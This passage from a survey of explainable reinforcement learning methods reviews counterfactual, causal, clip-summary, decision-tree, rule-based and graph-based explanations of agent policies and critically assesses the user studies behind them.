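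Huber and colleagues set a harder task, using three Pac-Man agents, each trained to do one thing: chase blue ghosts, eat power pills or avoid ghosts. Participants had to name the object that mattered most to each agent. They averaged 1.65 correct answers out of 3 with GANterfactual-RL, 1.18 with the older method and 0.8 without counterfactuals. The difference may be partly due to who remained in the study. The researchers excluded 7 of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group, but nobody in the group without counterfactuals, and one reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals. The explanations didn't help people choose the right agent for a given goal, such as surviving longer, or make them more satisfied. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the pictures.

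### Searching for the smallest change

If a state consists of a few named quantities instead of pixels, an engineer can find the nearest counterfactual state exactly. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, define the distance between two states as

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + number of categories that differ

where the sum covers numerical quantities, such as coordinates, and the categories are things like colours or destinations. Their program starts at the state in question and works outward, one unit of distance at a time. If the agent takes the same action in a neighbouring state, the program adds that state to the "robustness region" and goes on to its neighbours. If the action differs, the state is a counterfactual, and the program doesn't search beyond it. The user gets the region in which the action stays the same, and the closest states in which it changes.

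In the Taxi task, an agent fetches and delivers passengers on a 5 × 5 grid. In one state where the taxi had reached its passenger, the trained agent's robustness region contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. In another state, where the taxi still had to drive to the passenger, the region grew from one state halfway through training, when the agent drove the wrong way, to 125 at the end. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that good agents have small regions for actions that require precision and large ones for navigation. They also found a region of only two states for an agent moving forward in an empty room, and took this as a sign of a fragile decision. Users can't tell precision from fragility by the region's size alone, so they have to know which to expect.

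STACHE needs only a way to feed states to the policy and read its action, not a simulator or Q-values. It queries the agent on every state it reports, so the actions it reports are always the ones the agent would take. It works only for deterministic policies and states made up of discrete values, and large regions take a long time to search. For complex tasks, a faster version stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals.

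Some of the states may never occur. Only 404 of the 500 states in Taxi are reachable, and training gives an agent no reason to act sensibly in the others. How the state is described also affects which change is smallest. Suppose the robot would turn right if someone removed the "locked" sign, or if its battery were at 10% instead of 40%. Removing the sign has a distance of 1 and changing the battery level has a distance of 30, so STACHE would report only the sign. If the designers had recorded the battery level as low, medium or high, both changes would have a distance of 1 and STACHE would report both.

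### Situations the agent could really reach

A method called RACCER avoids impossible states by searching through the environment itself for a sequence of actions that leads to a state in which the agent would act differently. It gives priority to short sequences that the agent's policy is likely to produce and that reliably reach the same state, even if the environment is partly random. One version searches forward from the current state. Another goes back several steps and searches for different actions from there, which might show that the robot would now be turning right if it had waited for the lift.

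Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, present EARL, a software library that contains three versions of RACCER and an adaptation of GANterfactual-RL for states without pictures. They tested it on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing system. Each state has 38 features, such as the number of bikes at a station and the weather. For 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot, the methods gave these results:

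| Method | Plausible states | Features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | Under 0.001 seconds |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER, forward | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER, backward | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than half a day of training beforehand. Almost a fifth of the states it generated broke at least one of three basic rules, one of which is that a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity. RACCER's states always follow these rules because they come from the simulator, but the simulator must be able to restart from any chosen state.

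Even the method that changed the fewest features changed about 12 of the 38, so a user could hardly tell which change mattered. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the states, but the researchers accepted any change of action. An action consists of a source, a destination and a number of bikes, so moving eight bikes instead of seven would count. Someone who asks why the agent sent bikes to one station and not another would learn nothing from such a counterfactual. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations with users.

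### Following causes to a reward

None of these comparisons explains how an action brings about its result. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, each associated with an action. For the robot, calling the lift might affect the lift's position, which affects the robot's floor, which affects the delivery. A person has to draw the arrows, and a statistical model estimates how strongly each cause affects its result while the agent trains.

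The program answers "why this action?" by following the arrows from the action to the reward and reporting the beginning and end of the chain. It answers "why not that one?" by comparing the two actions' chains and reporting where they differ. For example, it might explain that an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II built a supply depot instead of barracks because it had one depot and needed three, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

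In one study, 120 people watched a StarCraft II agent and predicted its next actions. Those who received causal explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 on average, compared with 9.0 for those whose explanations only named relevant variables and 8.5 for those who received no explanation. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points. The causal explanations did not significantly increase trust in the agent.

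In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues point out that the statistical model in their earlier method describes the environment and not the policy. It therefore explains why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. If a robot's policy were to turn left whatever the situation, the explanation could still give a sensible reason for turning left, which is a serious drawback for an engineer looking for faults.

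Their new version takes its reasons from a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent, and keeps only those that also lie on the causal chain. It also predicts which later action the current one makes possible, because people often mentioned future actions when the researchers asked them to explain an agent's behaviour. Across six tasks, the tree correctly predicted between 68% and 97% of the agent's actions, and when it predicts the wrong action, the reasons taken from it can't be the agent's.

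In a study with 90 people, the new explanations helped most in a task where a person and an agent had to build something together. With them, participants chose the right action 81% of the time, compared with 50% with the earlier causal explanations and 46% with no explanation. In two other tasks, the new explanations were not significantly better than the earlier ones. The building task asked people what they themselves would do next, so the result shows that the explanations helped them cooperate with the agent, but it's weaker evidence that they understood its reasons.

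## Summarising a policy by showing selected moments

An operator who has just received the delivery robot may want to know how it usually behaves and where it is likely to fail, rather than why it made a particular decision. Recordings of whole trips would eventually show this, but most of the footage would be of empty corridors. Amir and Amir point out that viewers of long recordings may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. A policy summary reduces the recordings to a few clips, and the methods below differ mainly in how they choose those clips.

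### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm scores each state by its highest Q-value minus its lowest, and builds the summary while the agent is running. In their experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games:

1. Run the agent in a simulator, always keeping the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
2. Score each new state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, select the state. If it is full, select the state only if its score beats the lowest score in the summary, and drop the clip with that lowest score.
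4. Let the agent continue for ten more states, then save the 40 states in memory as a clip. The clip shows 29 states before the selected one, the selected state and the ten after it.
5. Wait until 50 states have passed since the last selection before selecting another, so that clips do not overlap.
6. Continue until the agent has played 50 games.

The summary includes the states around each selected moment because a single action is hard to interpret without context. For example, someone who watched a self-driving car for one second would not learn much about how it drives.

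Because the algorithm works in a single pass, it doesn't have to store whole runs, but it also can't go back for a better moment. Suppose the robot reaches a junction with a score of 12, which the algorithm selects, and 20 steps later reaches the ledge, with a score of 25. The clip ends ten steps after the junction, and the waiting rule makes the algorithm skip the ledge. Over 50 runs the robot will probably pass the ledge again, but a rarer danger might come up only once, and the algorithm could miss it. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm could easily work from stored recordings instead and pick the highest scores first.

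### Keeping the clips different

The most important states are often nearly identical. If the robot passes the ledge on every trip, all five clips might show the ledge. Amir and Amir's second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes the comparison in step 3. It compares the new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state's clip if the new state has a higher score.

Suppose the summary has room for three clips and already contains two ledges, with scores of 25 and 24, and a fork, with a score of 10. The robot then reaches a third ledge, with a score of 24.5. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the fork, which has the lowest score, and the summary would show three ledges. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new ledge with the most similar clip, which is one of the other ledges, so it would keep the fork.

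This requires a way to measure how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists of features. The rule is also better at preserving variety already in the summary than at adding more. For example, if the robot reaches a lift, a state with a score of 5, and the most similar state in the summary is the fork, the rule excludes the lift even though no clip shows one.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man

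To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, with the game score hidden, and chose the agent they would want playing for them. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler ways of choosing five clips. One took the first clips of the agent's play, as if the viewer had watched until they ran out of time, and the other took clips at random. The odds of a correct choice were 12.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If a viewer would be right half the time with either simpler method, these ratios would raise that to about 92% and 70%, respectively. The advantage over random clips was statistically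 significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

The first clips misled people when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often described the strongest agent's play as risky, so Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game.

The second experiment, with 48 participants, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The two versions differed significantly only for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, where HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made the odds 4.2 times as high. Participants often explained their choices by saying they had seen the weaker agent get caught by a ghost or the better one eat ghosts.

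People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, they were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, although they chose better. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short summary may think it is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

These are good results for choosing between agents of different skill, but they do not show that viewers could predict an agent's next action. They also all come from one game in which skill is easy to see.

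### Showing people the critical states

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether critical states help people decide when to rely on an agent and when to take over from it. Their first study used Pong, where the player's actions matter only when the ball is about to arrive. They put together five sets of critical states by hand rather than taking them from a trained agent, and each set had at most one error. The 72 participants either saw one of these sets or read that the agent wins 95% of its games. They then rated how much they trusted the agent and said in which of six situations they would take control.

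Participants who saw a set in which the agent made a wrong move were significantly less willing to use the agent and more likely to think it needed their help. Leaving out a critical state, or including one that wasn't critical, did not significantly change these ratings. People who saw such sets took control more often, but this could have been chance (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the correct set also chose to take control in a critical situation when they had no need to, even though they had seen the agent handle a similar one well.

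Each of the six groups had only about 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, its results suggest that people notice a wrong action much more readily than an omission.

For the second study, Huang and colleagues trained two agents to steer a car past slower traffic. One trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps, while the other trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. Their crash rates were close, but the second agent failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. To avoid showing similar states, the researchers grouped the most critical 10% of states into ten clusters, based on similar activity in the last hidden layer of the agent's network, and showed the most critical state from each cluster.

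Each of the 60 participants learned about both agents from either these ten critical states, randomly chosen states, or a one-minute recording. They then said how likely they were to take control in seven critical situations. Those who had seen the critical states said they were significantly more likely to take over from the worse agent than from the better one, while the other two groups made no such distinction. Participants' reported trust followed the same pattern, but the result was not statistically significant.

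Seeing the critical states also made people less likely than the other two groups to take over from either agent. Huang and colleagues count this as increased trust, but the benefit is doubtful for the worse agent, which failed in some of the situations people were judging. A passenger might correctly tell which of two cars drives better and still rely too much on the worse one.

### When a missing critical state is a warning

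Huang and colleagues also have an argument for how a supervisor should use the critical states once the agent is running. Any situation falls into one of three cases:

- The person does not consider it critical. They don't mind what the agent does, so they leave it alone.
- Both the person and the agent consider it critical. The person has already seen and approved what the agent does in such states, so they should trust it.
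- The person considers it critical but the agent does not. They should take control at once.

In one example, a self-driving car's critical states include red lights and pedestrians on a crossing, but not pedestrians crossing elsewhere. A passenger who remembers this would be ready to brake when someone steps into the road away from a crossing. Without the summary, the passenger could not tell this situation from one the car handles well.

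For the argument to hold, the passenger must know the task well enough to recognise critical situations unaided and must work out from ten examples what else the agent treats as critical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge both demands and suggest showing additional states to correct people's conclusions. The passenger must also notice when something is missing from the examples, and the Pong study gives little evidence that people do.

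Even a careful passenger could draw the wrong conclusion from a state's absence from the summary. The state may be missing only because ten clusters were too few, and an agent may act correctly in a state it does not treat as critical. The opposite error is worse, because a passenger who doesn't realise that a situation is dangerous, such as black ice on a clear road, will leave the agent alone.

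### Different clips for different purposes

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) argue in *Summarizing agent strategies* that the choice of clips should depend on what the viewer needs to do. In their example of search-and-rescue robots, clips of important states might all show a robot avoiding a collapsing building. A summary designed for wide coverage would also show it finding its way in poor visibility, coming across a fire and dealing with victims in several places. Clips of important states may be best for finding a robot's blind spots, but someone choosing between two robots needs to see where they behave differently.

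HIGHLIGHTS is poorly suited to that last purpose. Two good agents will often find the same states important and take the same action there, so their summaries may look alike even if the agents differ everywhere else. *I Don't Think So* therefore presents an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, which runs two agents together:

1. Let one agent, the leader, play, and ask the other in every state what it would do.
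2. When they disagree, let the second agent play on alone for a few steps and record the result.
3. Return to the state where they disagreed, and continue with the leader.
4. After ten games, swap the roles and repeat, because the leader determines which situations come up.
5. Score each disagreement by how far apart the two paths end, and show the top five with both agents on the screen at once.

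The method requires Q-values from both agents and a simulator that can return to a saved state. Like COViz, it measures importance by the difference in value between the ends of the two paths. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, because the agents may use different scales, and then adds the two agents' values for each end state.

This score is high when both agents rate the end of the same path higher. It can miss disagreements between agents with different goals. Suppose a fast car and a cautious car each rate the end of their own path at 0.9 and the end of the other's at 0.3. Both ends then have a total of 1.2, so the importance is 0, even though someone choosing between speed and caution would want to see this disagreement.

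In one study, 74 people compared three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one of its five clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

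The second study gave weaker results. Its 45 participants judged which of two driving agents gave higher priority to a certain goal, such as keeping its distance. For one pair of agents, participants did significantly better with disagreements, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which was the other agent's preferred lane. On another question, they did somewhat worse with disagreements, because in some clips the agent that tried to keep a clear lane had no cars in front of it and could drive faster than the agent trained for speed. Participants had no clear preference between the methods.

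### Examples from which a viewer can work out the rest

Viewers have to guess what an agent will do in states that the summary doesn't show, so some researchers look for the examples that make those guesses most accurate. This requires a model of how people guess, and the main ones used have been imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the viewer connects features of a state directly with an action. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer first infers which rewards the agent is pursuing and then works out how to earn them.

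Two people can learn different things from the same clip. A viewer who sees the delivery robot turn left at a staircase might conclude that it turns left at stairs. Another might conclude that it avoids places where it could fall, and would expect it to keep away from an open loading dock too. Examples chosen for the second viewer could leave the first not knowing what the robot does at a dock.

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues found in simulations that a program reconstructs a policy less accurately from examples chosen for a different kind of learner. In a study with people, they found that viewers reason differently in different contexts, and that matching the examples to their reasoning can improve their predictions. A designer usually doesn't know how a particular viewer will reason, so Amir and colleagues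 suggest choosing examples that work reasonably well for several kinds of learner, or first showing people a small summary and testing what they conclude from it.

### Letting the user ask for clips

An operator who already suspects a fault may prefer to search for clips with ASQ-IT, the tool that finds scenes with a chosen start and end. An expert first defines a set of simple true-or-false statements about a state, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another car" (Amitai, Amir and Avni, *ASQ-IT*, 2025). The user picks from these statements in menus and can also specify what should change or stay the same during the clip.

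The tool translates the request into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example, "lane 1 *until* behind" describes a clip in which the car stays in lane 1 until it is behind another car. The tool searches the recording forward to find where a matching clip ends, then backward to find where it began. This search took about 0.2 seconds on average. The tool needs recordings of the agent but no Q-values, so errors in the agent's estimates cannot affect which clips it finds.

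People without training in logic could use the menus. In a study, 40 of them matched requests to videos and descriptions, choosing from four answers each time. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

The researchers then tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a fault. They built a driving agent that behaved normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two videos of the fault, guessed what triggered it, and then checked their guesses using either ASQ-IT or 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. A score of 3 means the participant named the exact trigger.

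| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People who named the exact trigger in the end | 4 | 1 |
| People who revised their guesses | 6 | 1 |
| Average number of videos watched | 30 | 47 |

Three of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group had the right trigger among their guesses but dropped it for a vaguer one. They could not request the clips that would have confirmed it. One complained that seeing the same behaviour repeatedly did not help, because they needed a case that might prove them wrong. People using ASQ-IT could check a guess by asking for clips with a car in lane 2, then for clips with a car in other lanes.

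With 13 people, these numbers are only suggestive, and the two groups started from different levels. The task also suited ASQ-IT, because its menus included both parts of the trigger, the lane and the position relative to another car. Participants could not have searched for a fault that depended on speed, which they asked to be able to specify. When a search finds nothing, it is also hard to tell whether the agent can't do what the user described or the situation didn't come up in the recordings. Amitai and colleagues expect the two tools to work best together, with HIGHLIGHTS for a first impression and ASQ-IT for following it up.

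### What an update changed

Developers often retrain agents, and a new version may be worse than the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied whether people notice. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small board, and corrected actions they disagreed with. The system then switched to whichever ready-made policy best matched the corrections. In most groups, participants saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. They did this five times.

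One group saw the two policies compared on the board where they had made their corrections, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no comparison and had to accept every update. The researchers analysed results from 280 people, counting a choice as correct if the chosen policy scored higher on average over 18 boards.

When the update had made the agent worse, the group that saw the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The group that saw the original board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, so it accepted most of the harmful updates. People in this second group were better at judging performance on the original board, and they felt they could see more clearly how their corrections had changed the agent. They apparently took the replay, which was accurate for that board, as evidence about the others.

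The researchers found the most informative board by using the correct rewards to calculate both policies' scores on every board. But a system that can do this could simply report which policy has the higher average. In practice, people give feedback because the designers have not managed to write down exactly what they want, so the correct scores would not be available.

The board with the biggest difference can also be unrepresentative. If an update gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses five on the last, it is better on average, but the comparison would show the loss. That may suit someone worried about accidents, but not someone who wants the higher average.

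### Summaries of teams

Video suits robots and cars better than software such as an investment adviser, for which Amir and colleagues suggest text or charts. Teams of agents are also hard to follow on video, especially if each member acts on its own and sees only what is nearby. Saulières describes a summary made up of landmarks, the milestones an agent tries to reach.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises a team's run as a diagram of completed tasks. Suppose robot 1 fetches a key and then helps to open a gate, while robot 2 clears a path and then helps with the same gate. The algorithm goes through each robot's list of tasks and creates a box for each new task, or adds the robot's name if the task already has a box. It draws an arrow from each task to the robot's next one, then removes arrows that repeat what longer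 chains already show. In the resulting diagram, arrows lead from the key and the path to the gate, whose box has both robots' names. There is no arrow between the key and the path, because neither robot's record shows which came first.

For a search-and-rescue team of nine agents with seven tasks, the diagrams had eight boxes and about eight arrows. An older method, which draws a separate graph for each agent, needed 534 boxes. But each small diagram covers only one run, while the large graphs cover 100, and the team's 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. An arrow shows only the order in which an agent did things in that run, and the team might have been able to do them in the reverse order.

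In a study with 20 people, participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older graphs. They saw the three most common plans as a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules, so the study tested the content of the diagrams more than the drawings. They rated the new summaries as more complete, but not significantly easier to understand.

### Critical moments or typical ones?

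Critical moments are usually rare. If the robot reaches a dangerous ledge in one clip out of a hundred, five random clips have only about a 5% chance of including the ledge. The operator would need around 300 random clips for a 95% chance of seeing it. This is the main reason for selecting clips by importance. The driving study supports this approach, since people who saw random states couldn't tell the two agents apart.

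Five clips of ledges don't show how the robot behaves in the corridors where it spends its day. An operator might conclude that the robot is always close to falling, or might never learn that it blocks people's way in one out of ten random clips. Five random clips would show this habit at least once 41% of the time. HIGHLIGHTS selects clips using the agent's own Q-values, so it can miss faults that the rewards ignore. Unless the designers included a penalty for blocking someone's way, doing so hardly affects the Q-values, and HIGHLIGHTS might never show it, however many episodes it searched.

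A clip can also show the right event but leave out its context. In the debugging study, users of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV complained that the clips concentrated on the moments around a crash and sometimes omitted what had caused it. Starting each clip earlier would help, but fewer events would then fit in the same time.

Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes based their choice of agent on a single event, and recommended telling viewers how likely each situation is. For example, an operator could see the ledge clip with a note that the robot reached such a place on 3 of its last 200 trips, then a few random clips to show an ordinary day. The right mix of clips depends on what the viewer needs them for. Someone deciding whether the robot may work near stairs unsupervised mostly needs critical moments, while a colleague who shares a corridor with it mostly needs typical ones.

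Researchers can test a particular mixture by asking viewers to predict the agent's actions in states they have not seen. Amir and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy separately for important states and common ones. A single average would mostly reflect common states, so a summary could score well even if its viewers could not predict what the robot does at a ledge.

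## Describing the policy with a simpler model or in words

A clip shows what the delivery robot actually did at one staircase, and viewers have to guess what it does at others. A rule such as "if there are stairs ahead, turn left" covers every staircase, but it may be wrong about what the robot does. Researchers write descriptions of a policy as decision trees, formulas, logical rules, graphs or ordinary sentences, all of which have to leave something out to stay readable.

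### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, each leading to another question or to an action. A straightforward way to build one is to record the trained agent and fit a tree to its states and actions. But these recordings contain only states that the agent reaches, so after one mistake the tree may reach a state unlike any in its training data and make more mistakes there.

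An older algorithm, DAGGER, avoids this by running the tree and labelling the states it reaches with the original policy's actions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to this procedure and called the result VIPER:

1. Run the original policy for a few episodes, and record its states and actions.
2. Give each recorded state a weight, and draw a new dataset in which states with higher weights appear more often.
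3. Fit a decision tree to this dataset with a standard algorithm, CART.
4. Run the new tree for a few episodes, label each state it reaches with the action the original policy would take there, and add these examples to the recordings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best in testing.

The weight is the most that a single wrong action could cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

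If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the highest Q-value minus the lowest, the same criticality score HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. For agents without Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of the action probabilities instead.

### Which mistakes the weights prevent

Suppose the robot's recordings contain 90 corridor states, 5 ledges and 5 forks. Their weights are 0.4, 25 and 10, so ledges make up 59% of the new dataset, forks 24% and corridors only 17%. The following table compares four small trees that each make one kind of mistake:

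| The tree's mistake | Agreement with the policy | Weighted error | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best move in 10 corridor states | 90% | 4 | 2 |
| Second-best move at all 5 ledges | 95% | 125 | 0.5 |
| Wrong door at all 5 forks | 95% | 50 | 50 |
| Fatal move at all 5 ledges | 95% | 125 | 125 |

The last column adds up V(s) − Q(s, the tree's action) over the 100 states. Bastani and colleagues proved that if the states come from the tree's own runs, these losses account for the whole difference in return between the tree and the original policy. (The proof assumes a fixed number of steps and no discounting.)

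The first tree agrees with the policy least often of the four, but its mistakes barely matter. The weights correctly rank it above the trees that fall down the stairs or lose deliveries. But the second tree is penalised as heavily as the fourth, because the weights are calculated as if any wrong move at the ledge were the fatal one. VIPER uses them despite this inaccuracy because a weight that depends only on the state works with CART unchanged.

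Agreement can be even more misleading than in this table. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy matches the best policy in every state except one, where it misses the turn to the reward and so earns nothing. Another policy goes the opposite way from the best policy at almost every step but reaches a second reward nearly as large.

The weights are only as accurate as the Q-values. For the robot that learned from recordings without falls, the ledge would get a lower weight than the corridor. A small tree might then leave out the ledge, and an engineer reading it would not learn that the robot steps off.

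### What engineers can do with a small tree

In Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that achieved the perfect score of 21. DAGGER without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents.

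A tree is also much easier to check by computer than a neural network. In a simplified Pong, where the player bounces a ball off a wall, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests. But a logic solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one question to the top of the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

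The original network did not make this mistake, but the researchers could not know whether it made others. The proof applies only to the tree, so an engineer gets the guarantee only by installing the tree on the robot, not by keeping the network and using the tree to explain it.

### Formulas for continuous actions

Trees that end in fixed actions are awkward for steering or motor forces, which can take any value in a range. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* describes a method that divides the states into regions and fits a linear formula to the agent's actions in each. Each state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest.

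The method starts with one region and one formula. It uses the agent's Q-function to evaluate the formula's actions in states far from the region's centre. It then groups the states with the lowest Q-values into clusters, whose centres become the centres of new regions, and the process repeats. In a simulated moon landing, the method used 56 formulas on average, compared with 152 when the new centres were chosen at random, though the random version received slightly more reward.

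Selecting states by their Q-values has a drawback, because a low Q-value may mean either that the formula gives a bad action or that the state is bad whatever the agent does. Subtracting the Q-value of the formula's action from that of the agent's action would separate the two cases.

In the hill-climbing task Mountain Car, one run produced just three formulas. Here x is the car's position and v its velocity:

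| Centre of region | Force |
|---|---|
| Left slope | −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660 |
| Near the bottom | −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567 |
| Right slope | 1 |

A car at rest near the bottom, at x = −0.573, gets a force of about −0.5, to the left. If it is already moving right at 0.02, the force is about +0.3. So the car first backs up the left slope, then accelerates as it rolls down, and pushes right at full force once it is on the right slope. Someone who knows the task can check this strategy by reading it. Hardly anyone could do that for the two-legged robot in the same study, which needed about 117 formulas with 24 inputs each.

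### Logical rules

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, turn an agent's behaviour into rules made from concepts that people have chosen. In their warehouse task, two robots carry shelves to a delivery point. The researchers first define statements such as "a requested shelf is one cell to the north". They translate each recorded state into these statements, and a program then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the recorded actions. One of the rules it found, in plain English, is

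*Move forward if you are carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.*

This rule makes sense, but the rules as a whole described the robots poorly. The researchers measured the match with the activation rate, the share of the agent's actions that the rules would also have produced in the same state. It rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules captured loading a shelf better than turning, probably because a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns. When the researchers applied the rules to larger warehouses, the rates generally fell, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high.

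The activation rate also doesn't count false alarms. A rule that always predicted "move forward" would have a rate of 100% for that action, since it would be right every time the robot moved forward. An engineer should therefore also check how often the robot takes the predicted action when a rule applies.

A description can be small and exact if it covers only part of the behaviour. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield, a separate program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. A first tree sorts states into four groups:

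- safe, if every action has an acceptable risk,
- critical, if only some do,
- dangerous, if none do, and
- unsafe, if the accident has already happened.

A second tree then shows which actions the shield allows in states like the current one. For a three-lane motorway, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries. Representing it as a single tree took 555 nodes, while the first tree in the hierarchy had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged 45.

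Under a shield designed only to prevent falls, the robot's ledge would be critical and the fork would be safe, even though choosing the wrong door loses the delivery. The trees do not show which allowed action the agent will choose. Computing the shield also requires a model of the environment that includes the probability of each outcome.

### Graphs of abstract states

A rule specifies what the agent does in a certain situation but not what usually happens next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) shows how to group similar states into abstract states, draw arrows between them and label each arrow with the probability of that transition. For the delivery robot, an arrow might lead from "waiting for the lift" to "in the lift" with a probability of 0.9.

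The groups need names that people can understand. CAPS (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes each group in a sentence. According to Saulières, it also highlights the most important groups, using Huang and colleagues' idea of critical states. With CAPS's graphs, users interpreted the agents' policies correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. But someone has to define the concepts used in the sentences beforehand, which can be a lot of work in a complex task.

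Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, avoid this by grouping states according to which inputs the policy relies on. Each group has a list g of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each input. To test the list, they move the inputs of a state s toward their values in a baseline state b, normally the start of the episode:

ŝ = g · s + (1 − g) · b

A score of 1 leaves an input unchanged, and a score of 0 replaces it with its baseline value. Training adjusts the groups and scores to make the scores as low as possible while hardly changing the policy's action probabilities.

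An input can score 0 even if the policy depends on it, so the scores are easy to misread. In Mountain Car, both inputs score 0 in one group because the policy acts there as it does at the start. If the robot's baseline were an empty corridor where it moves forward, "no stairs ahead" could score 0 in every state where the robot moves forward, even though it would turn if there were stairs.

Grouping states can also hide where the agent came from. Suppose the robot passes through the same corridor on its way from the kitchen to the office and from the lobby to the lift. If the corridor is a single group, the graph shows arrows from it to both the office and the lift, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the robot sometimes goes from the kitchen to the lift.

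Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by inspecting the results of several runs, and they did not test the graphs with users.

### States to aim for

Instead of describing every group, Luss and colleagues show the states through which the agent usually leaves it. Their method, SSX, first calculates the most likely path between each pair of states under the agent's policy. It then groups states that are connected by likely paths, and counts how many paths out of a group Φ pass through each state s:

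C(s, Φ) = number of most likely paths from other states in Φ to states outside Φ that pass through s

The method chooses the states with the highest counts as strategic states, while favouring states that are far apart. In a grid with four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doors. In larger games, the method uses only states within a few moves of the current one, so it explains the agent's next intermediate goal rather than its whole policy.

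A strategic state may have low criticality. If the robot takes the lift on most trips, the lift door is strategic, but a wrong move there might delay the robot by only a few seconds. The ledge is highly critical, but nobody would want the robot to head for it.

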